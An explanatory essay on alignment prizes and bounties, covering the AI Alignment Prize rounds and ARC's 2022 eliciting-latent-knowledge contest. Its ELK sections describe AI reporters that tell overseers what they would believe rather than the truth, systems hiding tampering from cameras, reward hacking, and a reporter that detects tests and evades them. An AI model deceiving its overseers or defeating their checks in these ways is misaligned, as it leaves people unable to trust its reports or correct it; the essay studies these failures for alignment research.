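# Cash prizes and bounties for AI alignment problems: who answered them and what they produced

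## Why alignment researchers offer prizes for formal problems

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The field is young and small. In autumn 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked into alignment prizes and estimated that about 1,560 person-years of full-time work had gone into AI safety since 2000, including policy work. It also guessed that the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that carry a million dollars each, had drawn more than twice as many hours. The researcher spent about sixteen hours on the investigation and later doubted the comparison, so neither figure deserves much weight, but they show why prizes appeal to a field short of people.

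Since 2017 alignment researchers have, on a modest scale, offered money to anyone who solves or makes progress on problems they could not solve themselves. The sums run from $500 for a single proof to a pool of at least $100,000, and some people have suggested far larger ones. The researchers hope to reach people who could solve a problem but are busy with something else, and who would spend a few weeks on it in return for a clear question and a chance of being paid.

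A grant could in principle serve the same purpose, but a grant-maker has to choose the researcher in advance. Delaney's essay *AI safety prizes* describes grants as push funding and prizes as pull funding, because a prize-giver pays afterwards and only for work that succeeded. On this account, a prize suits a problem when nobody can predict who will solve it and a valid solution is easy to check. Nobody can say with much confidence who will make the next advance in alignment, which favours prizes, but checking solutions is difficult. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize.

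*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its developers want to train it with rewards to tell the truth about whether a robber has taken the diamond. Suppose someone replaces the camera feed with a convincing fake picture. The developers conclude from the picture that the diamond is safe and reward the AI for agreeing. An AI that reports what people would believe then gets as much reward as one that reports what it knows. The developers cannot test whether the AI told the truth, because in the cases that matter they do not know the truth themselves.

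### Handing a problem to a stranger

For prizes, a problem is *formal* when its author has stated it precisely enough that a person with a different background can tell what counts as a solution. The statement must stand alone and include a test of success. To attract anyone, the offer must also give people a reason to care.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with no connection to the ARC Prize for the ARC-AGI puzzles, wrote one of the clearest problem statements in the field. ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* opens with a question about a square grid of numbers in which only some entries are known. Can an algorithm decide, within a stated time, whether some choice of the missing numbers would make the grid positive semidefinite (a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues)? A computer scientist can start on this without having read anything about AI. Most alignment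 problems are not stated in that form. Before Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez ran their own contest, they had to look for a problem statement. In *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, Wasil offered $20 for a link to a helpful existing framing of the alignment problem and $500 for a good new one. They wanted something that bright high-school and college students, and people who knew no machine learning, could follow.

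A clear test of success assures entrants that organisers cannot dismiss a correct answer, and it spares organisers weeks of reading. For the matrix questions, ARC promised to accept either an algorithm or a proof that no fast algorithm exists, and the proof could rest on any hardness assumption in the published literature. ARC expected a correct answer to be about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, and it reserved the right to reject a solution it could not understand. Other prizes depend instead on the approval of a few experts. Rethink Priorities thought such a prize would do little to persuade researchers elsewhere to commit their time, since they could not tell beforehand what a winning entry would look like.

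A solver can work on a formal problem without knowing why it matters for alignment, but the organisers need to get that reason right. ARC explained that its matrix questions came out of a search for efficient ways to estimate quantities such as the variance of a neural network's output. For a later contest, also about estimating what networks do, ARC traced its motivation further back, to the question of whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing the system on many inputs may not settle that, because an intelligent system may not be fooled by the test, so ARC wants methods that work from the network's internals. This reasoning has several steps, and if one is wrong, the organisers will have paid for a correct answer to a question that has no bearing on alignment.

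Problems that meet these requirements tend to be side questions, because the central parts of alignment are hard to state exactly. ARC acknowledged in 2026 that its earlier prizes were either more pedagogical or less central to its research agenda. AI Alignment Awards, the contest that Wasil and Jimenez went on to run, faced a related difficulty. When a critic asked for more precise grading, the organisers agreed that precise criteria were preferable but replied that many core problems, including the two they had chosen, were not yet defined well enough to allow them. Rethink Priorities listed among its reasons for scepticism the possibility that alignment has no problems that are both important and ready for outsiders to work on. ARC now sees some hope, since it thinks it can make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score step by step.

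Organisers have also offered prizes for reasons other than getting solutions. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of its 2022 contest, that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. AI Alignment Awards said that its main target audience was people who had never done alignment research, and that it did not expect newcomers to find a full solution. The problems in such contests serve partly to test potential researchers, and an entry that fails in an interesting way can be worth paying for.

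### Four kinds of offer

How exactly the organisers can state their problem goes a long way towards settling what kind of offer they can make.

Researchers who offer a *bounty* promise a sum for a specified result and pay only if someone delivers it. For example, ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of the matrix questions, and kept each offer open for three months or until somebody solved the problem.

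In a *contest*, researchers set a deadline and pay for the best entries, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposed way to train an AI system to report what it knows. A proposal had to avoid the failures ARC had already described, but it could still win if ARC then thought of a new one.

A *leaderboard* is a contest in which a computer ranks the entries. In 2026 ARC asked for algorithms that predict the average output of a small neural network with random weights, and ranked them by their error within a fixed limit on computation. The contest still needed some human judgement, because ARC planned a separate prize for its favourite algorithmic contribution and warned that contestants could cheat the tool that counts their computation.

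An *open-theme prize* is a contest without a set problem. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment. The work could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length, but it had to contain new ideas. They said openly that the judging would be subjective.

When organisers pay a bounty in full, they believe that somebody has solved the problem. A contest payment shows only that the organisers preferred an entry to the others or that it met a standard they set, and the problem may be as open as before. An unpaid bounty is harder to interpret. The problem may be very hard, the right people may never have seen the offer, or they may have decided that $5,000 did not cover the risk of getting nowhere.

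### Outsiders and new ideas

For each of these offers, we can ask who responded, what was new in the work they sent, and how the judging affected the result. Both the respondents and the new contributions are hard to count.

An *outsider* is an entrant who, when entering, was neither employed or funded to do alignment research nor already collaborating with the organisers. The distinction matters because a prize that attracts only people who already work on alignment mostly moves them from one problem to another. A colleague of the author made this point in the Rethink Priorities study, and also worried that because people with established careers in computer science already earn well, those most motivated by cash may not be the strongest researchers. Organisers have differed on where to draw the line between insiders and outsiders, and on whether to draw it at all. When a professional alignment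 researcher asked whether to enter the 2017 prize or leave it to others, Mowshowitz and Slepnev answered that they certainly did not want to exclude experts. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records that ARC barred Holden Karnofsky, who sat on its board, from receiving a prize in its 2022 contest. That rule still left the contest open to professional alignment researchers elsewhere.

The words "when entering" matter in the definition because some winners take jobs in alignment afterwards, perhaps because of the prize. A reader who looks them up years later may wrongly conclude that the contest reached nobody new. Readers can also mistake someone with ties to the field for a newcomer. Alex Turner won a share of the AI Alignment Prize for a paper on training AI systems to limit their side effects, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2019) announced this as a success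 for one of its former interns. But a former intern may have no alignment funding when he enters, and it is unclear from CHAI's short notice whether Turner had any. Entrants can also ask for anonymity, as one did in ARC's 2022 contest, and then nobody outside the organising group can tell whether they were new to the field.

A *new idea* is a contribution that the organisers say they did not already have, or that they or others later used. The definition uses both tests because neither is reliable alone. Only the organisers know what they had already thought of, but they have some interest in reporting that their prize brought in new ideas. They may also undersell an entry that resembles a half-formed thought they never wrote down. Winning a prize does not prove that an idea was new. ARC reserved its top award of $50,000 for proposals it had not considered that were promising enough or took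 a new idea to defeat. But it also promised smaller awards for promising ideas it already knew, and said it was not trying to reward novelty alone, so counting its prizes would overstate the number of new ideas. The open-theme prize of 2017 required entries to be novel, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had also put up the money, alone made the final judgement of each entry.

Other people can check whether a winning entry was later used, by looking for papers that build on it or for a change in the organisers' own research. But use takes time to appear, so this measure favours older prizes, whose winners have had years to find readers. It also misses entries that were valuable because they showed the organisers that a line of work was hopeless, since people rarely cite their reasons for not doing something.

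Judges decide which entries the public hears about, and entrants who know who the judges are may write to please them. Delaney names this as a drawback of expert panels, where an entry can win by looking good as well as by being good. An exact test removes much of that temptation, but entrants will then satisfy the letter of the test, and they can win by exploiting any gap between it and what the organisers wanted.

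### The seven offers

The earliest offer was the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019 according to the Alignment Forum. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it, and Christiano at first paid for it. In 2022 ARC sponsored the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer. In 2022 and 2023 AI Alignment Awards, funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy, offered prizes for work on goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, and on designing systems that let people shut them down. ARC offered the matrix completion bounties in 2023. In 2025 the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offered two bounties on natural latents, which are variables that capture everything two observations share and can be recovered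 from either one alone. Since 2026 ARC and the competition host AIcrowd have run the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the leaderboard on random neural networks.

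## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

The AI Alignment Prize, the only open-theme prize among the seven offers, ran for four rounds, and entrants in each chose their own subject.

### Terms and judging

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, invited people to publish something new about alignment and send them a link between 3 November and the end of December 2017. They promised to split $5,000 among one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place. They would accept a paper showing that alignment was less of a problem than people thought, but they excluded general AI research and work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems. No institution backed the prize. The two organisers read the entries and left the final decision to Christiano.

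One reader commented that he was unsure what kind of writing the organisers wanted, and asked what chance he had of contributing anything useful if professionals were entering too. Another pointed out that public entries gave people a reason to wait, since late entrants could learn from earlier ones. At least three of the entries linked in the comments are dated the last day for entries.

The entries varied widely. One person proposed filling a simulated world with artificial agents, watching them live through good and bad events, and bringing the kindest into our world. Another wanted to replace maximising a goal with homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature within bounds. A third offered a parenting metaphor that might persuade the public to take the problem seriously.

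Slepnev answered many entrants by email and kept repeating one criticism, which he then published in *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (Slepnev, 2018). He wrote that entrants were building their proposals out of things like desire, empathy and respect, which nobody knows how to construct. Training a neural network to imitate human values would not help, he argued, because an imitation can pass many tests and still behave well for the wrong reasons. When one entrant defended sketching a whole design first, he replied that contestants should perhaps try to "advance the frontier of understanding by one inch". With no specific problem set, many entrants had evidently tried to solve all of alignment at once, while the judges were looking for something much smaller.

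The judges disliked John Maxwell's overall proposal for building a friendly AI, but they gave him $2,000 for a post describing it because they found the philosophical ideas around it intriguing.

### The four rounds

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported in *Announcement* that the first round drew more than 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for. They raised that round's prize pool from $5,000 to $15,000 and promised at least $10,000 for each later round.

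| Round | Dates | Entries | Prizes | People paid | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov to 31 Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 Jan to 1 Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | 6 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 Apr to 30 Jun 2018 | from 12 people | 2 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 Jul to 31 Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | 5 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The most accessible summary of these figures, on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a total of $50,000, but its amounts for the four rounds add up to $60,000. It also lists 6, 5, 2 and 4 as the numbers of winners in each round, but these are the numbers of prizes. Two researchers shared the first prize in round two, and two others shared a prize in round four. The 17 prizes went to 14 different people, because several people won more than once.

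Entries fell most sharply between the second and third rounds, though part of the drop came from a change in counting. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants in the third round, while in earlier rounds one person could submit several posts as separate entries. They suspected that two and a half months was too short, so they kept the fourth round open for five and a half months. They asked each person for a single entry and received ten.

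### What the winners argued

The first prize in round one went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure of something we care about tends to stop tracking it once we use the measure as a target. Garrabrant separated four ways this happens. Suppose an employer hires by a written test. In the *regressional* case, the top scorer was probably lucky on the day as well as able. In the *extremal* case, higher scores may go with better work among ordinary candidates, but not among the few near-perfect scorers, who may have done little except practise tests. In the *causal* case, the employer coaches staff for the test, and scores rise but the work does not improve. In the *adversarial* case, candidates who want the job for their own reasons may find out the questions in advance.

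David Manheim then helped Garrabrant turn the post into a paper, as MIRI's *New paper* (2018) records. Researchers still cite the paper, mostly when they discuss reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists all four variants and uses them to separate harmless drift from optimisation that seeks out the gap between measure and goal. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites the paper only for the general law, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) includes it in its references. These brief mentions come eight years after the blog post, and a search for citations of the post alone would miss them.

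Alexander Turner won a first prize in round four for *attainable utility preservation*, a method for discouraging an AI system from causing side effects. The designer gives the system its main goal and also a set of auxiliary goals, numbered 1 to N. For each auxiliary goal, Q(s, a) stands for how well the system could still do on that goal after taking action a in situation s. The system then pays a penalty for changing these numbers, compared with a baseline action a₀ such as doing nothing:

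penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, a₀)|

A cleaning robot that breaks a vase can no longer do well on any goal that needs the vase whole, so the penalty goes up. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which helps remove the incentive to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. The designer divides the penalty by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the reward for the main goal.

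*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets out the method in detail and names three limitations: the method requires computing the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, it offers no principled way to choose the weight that would meet a given safety target, and it gives no guarantee about how often the system will cause harm. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the method protects the agent's own options, whereas the paper's own approach is concerned with harm to whoever is in the agent's care. Such detailed criticism is a form of use, so Turner's idea passes the test of later use as clearly as Garrabrant's.

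The case is weaker for the other first prize in round four, which Garrabrant shared with Abram Demski for the *Embedded Agency* sequence. Theories of ideal decision-making usually place the agent outside the world it reasons about, and Demski and Garrabrant describe what goes wrong when the agent is part of that world. The best-known such theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. (Hutter shared the first prize in round two with Tom Everitt, for a paper on how learning agents can become misaligned.) AIXI assumes that its environment belongs to a certain class of computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this assumption fails when the environment may contain a second AIXI, because an environment containing one falls outside the class. Researchers are still working on the problem, then, but that does not establish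 that the sequence is the reason.

In round three, Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 for an essay explaining her *learning-theoretic agenda*, a programme for studying alignment with the mathematics of machine learning. The judges praised it for being much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. The nonprofit ALTER later offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda by October 2023, nearly as much as the AI Alignment Prize paid out in its four rounds combined.

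### Were the winners insiders?

Mowshowitz and Slepnev named the last winners in *Announcement* in 2019, and a commenter who worked on LessWrong then looked back over all the awards. As far as the commenter could see, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had financial support that let them give it their full attention. The commenter counted 16 awards instead of the 17 listed in the organisers' announcements, but this doesn't affect the argument.

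One winner, Turner, replied that this was wrong in his case. When he won his first prize, in round three, he was researching how to design molecules by computer and finishing his coursework. In his spare time he had worked on *whitelisting*, a method that lets an AI system make only approved kinds of change to its surroundings. He first developed it for his application to CHAI, the Berkeley centre that later announced his success, and extended it as the final project for a statistics course. He said he had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant. His reply partly settles whether he was an outsider when he won, which CHAI's notice leaves unclear. He was one in round three, by the definition used here, but had closer ties to the field by round four.

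The commenter then asked whether whitelisting had been the main thing on Turner's mind. Turner said it had, on and off, for a few months, at perhaps five to ten hours a week. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that winning took a long stretch of attention that many people with demanding jobs cannot spare. But Turner's other winning post in that round, which began with a remark of Demski's about the worst flaw in whitelisting, took about 13 hours from the first serious thinking to the finished text.

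The claim is mostly right for the other winners. The organisers listed seven of the 14 at institutes or universities where people studied alignment or closely related theory, namely MIRI, the Foundational Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Australian National University. They described Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Alex Zhu as unaffiliated, which leaves open whether the three were outsiders or had private support. They listed no affiliations in the last round, in which Ryan Carey and Wei Dai took the second prizes. A reasonable count is one clear outsider and three possible ones. The three unaffiliated winners received $5,000 between them. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won eight of the 17 prizes, worth $38,000 including Demski's share of one.

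The prize did not set a specific problem, so entrants had to know the field well enough to find one, which favoured people already in it. Its results therefore show who enters when no problem is specified, but not whether an outsider could have made progress on a clearly stated problem like the one ARC posed in its 2022 contest.

Finding newcomers was only part of the prize's purpose. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the top award in round two to Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper, a commenter objected that the paper was already under way and would have appeared without any prize. Christiano replied that he wanted good alignment work to reliably earn money. He thought that if he paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made the difference.

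Some established researchers said the prize changed what they published. Garrabrant told Mowshowitz and colleagues that his taxonomy had sat in his drafts folder for months, one-fifth written, and that finishing it got him writing in public. Kosoy, who was usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem, thought she would probably not have written her essay without the prize, or would have written it much later. These are the recollections of winners, who had reason to be grateful, but both describe a prize with loose rules bringing out ideas they had not thought finished enough to show.

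### Why the organisers stopped

Mowshowitz and Slepnev said officially that participation was falling each round and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. Slepnev, who had suggested the closure, explained further in the comments that the prize offered little money or prestige. He thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Prestige was a stronger draw, he thought, but it would shrink as entries fell, which would reduce entries further. The main drawback of continuing was the time it took. He also admitted that he did not enjoy working on a project that was not growing and had no good ideas for making it grow. He said that offering ten times the money might help but would mostly attract bad entries.

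Another commenter doubted that the decline would continue, since fewer entries would give each person a better chance of winning and the numbers ought to settle somewhere above zero. The chances did improve, with the organisers paying out at most $375 per entry in round one and $2,000 per entry in round four, when four entries in ten won something. Entrants could not know these figures in advance, but they could see from the previous announcement how small the field had become, and few of them responded. That supports Slepnev's view that money at this scale was not what motivated people.

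Slepnev attributed the early number of entries to novelty. A commenter suggested instead that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research entered at the start, then gave up when they saw how polished the winning work was. The commenter had felt this way in round two. Others said it was discouraging to compete against professionals who already had funding. One had stopped thinking about the prize because it seemed to go to people who would have done the work anyway.

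The timing of the drop in entries fits discouragement a little better than novelty. Entries held up in round two and fell sharply only after the judges gave first place to a long technical paper by two professional researchers. But the second round had also been running behind the first with several weeks to go, and four data points are too few to separate the explanations. Turner suggested surveying applicants, but nobody surveyed the people who stopped entering.

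One commenter argued that good research comes from a few people, and that newcomers would need to see more than a year of dependable prizes before they trusted the money enough to train for it. On that view, the organisers should have committed to many rounds in advance, which the commenter conceded would require a lot of money and trust.

The discussion persuaded Slepnev that the prize money would be better spent on bringing people into the field, and that a competition was probably the wrong way to do that because beginners need gradual rewards, not a single high-stakes chance. He suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring instead. Mowshowitz promised to write up his own lessons within a month and asked people to pester him if he did not. They did, and one of them later looked through his posts, found nothing, and asked whether he had ever published it.

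## The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge: the problem and the rules

ARC's 2022 contest gave every entrant the same problem, whereas the AI Alignment Prize had let entrants choose their own. ARC also provided a long report on the problem and a series of failed solutions to learn from. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) laid out the problem in the month or so before the contest opened. Christiano had judged the earlier prize, and he and Mark Xu were then the only people at ARC, which was about a year old.

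### The vault

The paper's main example is a diamond in a vault. Sensors and machinery protect the diamond, and the controls are too complicated for a person to work, so the owners build an AI system to do it. The system relies on a neural network, the *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the outcomes in some of the forecasts are good, and the owners train another model to imitate these judgements. The system then searches many sequences of actions for one whose forecast gets a high rating from this model.

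The ratings depend only on the footage, so a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a version in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens, and training pushes the system towards helping him.

Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible for the owners to install more cameras, but did not want people to depend on staying ahead of their own security system, since a more capable system might find a way round those cameras too.

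If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after someone has tampered with it, something in its internal computation must reflect the tampering. This is the *latent knowledge* of the title, information that the network uses but does not output. The owners add a second part to the network, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter were honest, the owners could reject any plan for which the answer was no, even if they never understood how the robber took the diamond.

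The authors want honest answers only to simple questions of this sort. They think that may be enough even for very powerful systems, because people who know they are safe and still in charge can work out the harder questions later.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. The owners let a weak AI system run the vault, so that people can tell exactly what happened from the footage and the actions and write down the right answers. Training then adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The owners hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases, where nobody could supply the right answer.

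To show how this might fail, the authors suppose that the predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The predictor calculates probabilities for some variables from the values of others, a step known as *inference*. One variable might be the voltage on a wire and another whether the diamond is in the room. The people who label the cases have their own Bayes net, with different variables. The authors do not think a real network would be this tidy, but they see no reason why a good training method should fail in the tidy case.

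One possible reporter is the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's variables into the ones a person uses. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks only of whether the diamond is in the vault, in the robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds where the predictor places the diamond and picks the human description that matches that location.

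Another is the *human simulator*. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

| Case | Where the diamond is | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the doors lock in time | In the vault | It is safe | "It is here" | "It is here" |
| Training: a robber takes it in full view | Gone | It is gone | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
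| Later: a robber leaves a perfect fake | Gone | It is safe | "It is gone" | "It is here" |

Training reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers are from the labels. Both reporters match every label in the training cases, so they have the same loss. More easy cases would not help, because the two reporters agree on all of those. A case like the one in the last row would separate them, but the person labelling it would write the wrong label, and the simulator would match that label.

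Labelling mistakes in the easy cases also favour the simulator, which can copy them and so get a lower loss than an honest reporter. The authors thought people could keep such mistakes very rare, perhaps by penalising only answers that are clearly wrong, or by training another AI system to point out where a labeller might have made a mistake. They set this problem aside because the main one remains even with perfect labels.

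### Builder and breaker

The authors treat research on this problem as a game. A *builder* proposes a way of training the reporter, and a *breaker* describes a conceivable world in which it fails, including how the predictor works inside and how people in that world answer questions. The builder says which reporter the training should produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail and argue that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that the training would find the good reporter after all. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to think of another world; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

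The breaker has to show only that this world is logically and physically possible, not that it is likely. But the reporter's failure in it must be flagrant, meaning the breaker has to argue that the system understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off is a good test, but one who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not, because it is unclear whether that counts as robbery.

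Astral Codex Ten warned its readers that many of the resulting objections would seem speculative, nitpicky or bizarre. The authors gave two main reasons for such a strict standard. They feared that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might stop working soon after systems reach human ability, leaving little time to find another. They also thought they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The disadvantage is that a strategy can fail this standard and still work on every system anyone builds. The authors acknowledged this and expected a practical attempt at the problem to use many of the ideas that had failed it.

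### One exchange in full

In one exchange, the builder tries to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool people watching the footage. The operator writes the labels because she knows what she did.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9 to hide a theft. An observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, which raises its loss. The direct translator gives the right answer, provided the predictor has recognised the trick.

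The breaker replies with a better simulator. The operator found flaw 9 by ordinary human thinking, so a patient enough observer could have found it too by checking all hundred flaws. The breaker therefore imagines a reporter that simulates this observer, reasoning as well as it can but only with human concepts. This reporter catches the operator's tricks whenever the predictor does. If the predictor misses one, the direct translator gets that case wrong too, so the training cases again give neither reporter an advantage. The two reporters differ later, when the vault's AI system finds an attack that depends on some fact about transistors that no human knows. The patient observer would see nothing suspicious, so the reporter that simulates the observer answers that the diamond is safe.

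The builder responds by extending what people know. AI assistants could do research on things like transistors and explain the results, and the operator could then stage attacks that depend on the new knowledge. A simulator limited to the old human concepts would get those cases wrong, so the translator would again do better. The authors assume, in the builder's favor, that the assistants are honest and that all the proposed methods for training them safely work.

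The breaker can still object that the predictor learned through *gradient descent*, which trains a neural network by making many small automatic adjustments, while people and their assistants learn by forming and testing hypotheses. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to reach the same knowledge with the same resources. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why. ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the system without it, because developers might otherwise leave it out. Within that limit, the predictor may know things that people and their assistants have not had time to discover, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed human would miss them.

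The builder could go further and have people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, however it was found. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and then people could not use it to label the things they care about. ARC calls the task of matching the two sets of concepts *ontology identification*. Most of its report is about this task, and it advised entrants to concentrate on it.

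### Penalties on the reporter

Since better labels had not solved the problem, the authors turned to the reporter's own structure. The owners can add a penalty to the quantity that training reduces:

total = loss on the labelled questions + penalty

When two reporters have the same loss, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is larger for the simulator.

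Penalizing complexity looks like a good way to favor the translator over the simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to translate between two sets of concepts. The breaker responds by making the predictor so large that this translation is more complex than the model of human reasoning.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people can see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or keep still. For each kind of object, the translator must store the exact pattern of cells, which takes space in proportion to the object's size. The simulator must store only how the objects behave, and the report argues that the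 space this takes grows more slowly with the object's size. If the objects are large enough, the simulator may be simpler than the translator, and the penalty then favours the wrong reporter.

Another idea was to penalise any reporter that would work with many different predictors. The simulator needs only the footage, so it would still give sensible answers if someone swapped in a different predictor, while the translator would produce nonsense. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a Chinese interpreter whom you suspect of inventing things. You play a recording in Klingon, and if the interpreter translates it fluently, your suspicion is confirmed. The breaker replies with a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives nonsensical answers if it is not. The check takes little extra computation, and it also adds little complexity if the predictor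 has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws would.

The authors were less sure that a penalty on computing time would fail. A simulator has to reason through the human model for every question, whereas a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. If the training questions are easy enough, this advantage disappears. But the authors told entrants they could not rule out that someone would find a way to generate questions hard enough to preserve it.

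### The terms

Entrants had until 15 February 2022 to make the builder's next move, competing for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. A proposal had to handle every counterexample on a list ARC published. An entrant could also argue that a feature on the list was impossible, or that two of the features could not occur together.

Much of the list of counterexamples came from the exchanges in the report. The list also covered some hopes that people had raised since, which Christiano had answered in ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. Some people hoped that extra sensors or experiments would expose any tampering, or that hidden tampering would resemble the visible kind, so that people could learn to recognise it. ARC therefore required strategies to work even if a convincing simulation had completely replaced the camera feed and no later action could reveal it, and even if the hidden attack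 had nothing recognisably in common with a visible one. ARC also paid $11,000 for four proposals made before the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It added the counterexamples that defeated those proposals to the list.

The list could also grow during the contest. If several entrants sent in similar ideas, ARC could post a comment that described the idea, credited them and gave a counterexample. Anyone who entered after that had to deal with the new counterexample as well. Unlike entrants to the AI Alignment Prize, who had a reason to wait, entrants to this contest had a reason to hurry, because an idea they had worked on for weeks might become ineligible just before they sent it in.

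ARC allowed several proposals from one person but promised only the prize that the best of them would have earned, and perhaps a little more. People could email an outline to find out whether it was likely to qualify, and could ask questions in the comments, however basic. ARC said it would try to answer them all, but warned that it might run out of time if it received more entries than expected. Feedback on an outline helped newcomers decide whether to continue before doing most of the work.

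ARC also told entrants that it suspected better data would not be enough, and that it would hold any proposal relying on behaviour alone to a higher standard. It preferred penalties that depend on the structure of the network. Anyone who proposed one was supposed to have at least one concrete case with all the listed features, and to check that the penalty favoured the translator there. Entrants could also submit a broad idea together with their own counterexample to it. This advice kept people from repeating work ARC had already done, though it may also have put off people with good ideas that ARC did not expect.

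The final decisions were at ARC's discretion, because, as it acknowledged, the rules of the game "aren't fully precise".

### What ARC wanted from it

ARC hoped for new strategies because it thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible ones and that many people could contribute. Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful about the problem. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution exists that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

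ARC's other stated aim was to teach people how it thinks. Karnofsky wrote, more bluntly, that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC worried that suitable people were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. But Karnofsky also urged people to enter even if they would never work there, and he was spending time on it himself.

He believed that money and talent were already available for reducing the risk from AI, but that people lacked clarity about how hard alignment is and what research would help. He argued that anyone who wanted an informed opinion on this should see some of the research up close, much as someone recommending a charity might visit it first. ELK suited this because the field was so young that entrants had no large literature to read, and they had to make only one move in a game, with several examples to follow.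 He had asked naive questions about a draft of the report himself, including why some very simple solutions would not work. The authors had assumed readers would see the reason, and they rewrote the passage.

Karnofsky also warned that the report was extremely dense and that nobody had tested it for clarity. He thought most people who tried the game would spend more than half their time working out the rules, and that many would not have the background to follow it. So although ARC had removed the need to know the alignment literature, entrants still needed some knowledge of machine learning, a tolerance for abstract argument and a good deal of free time.

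### No agreed test of success

An appendix to the report states the problem more exactly. The developers begin with a network, a loss function and a training method. To solve ELK, they must supply a modified network that does the original job about as well, runs in about the same time and costs about the same to train, but can also answer questions in ordinary language. If the modified network answers a question with A, there must be no other answer A′ that it unambiguously knows to be better.

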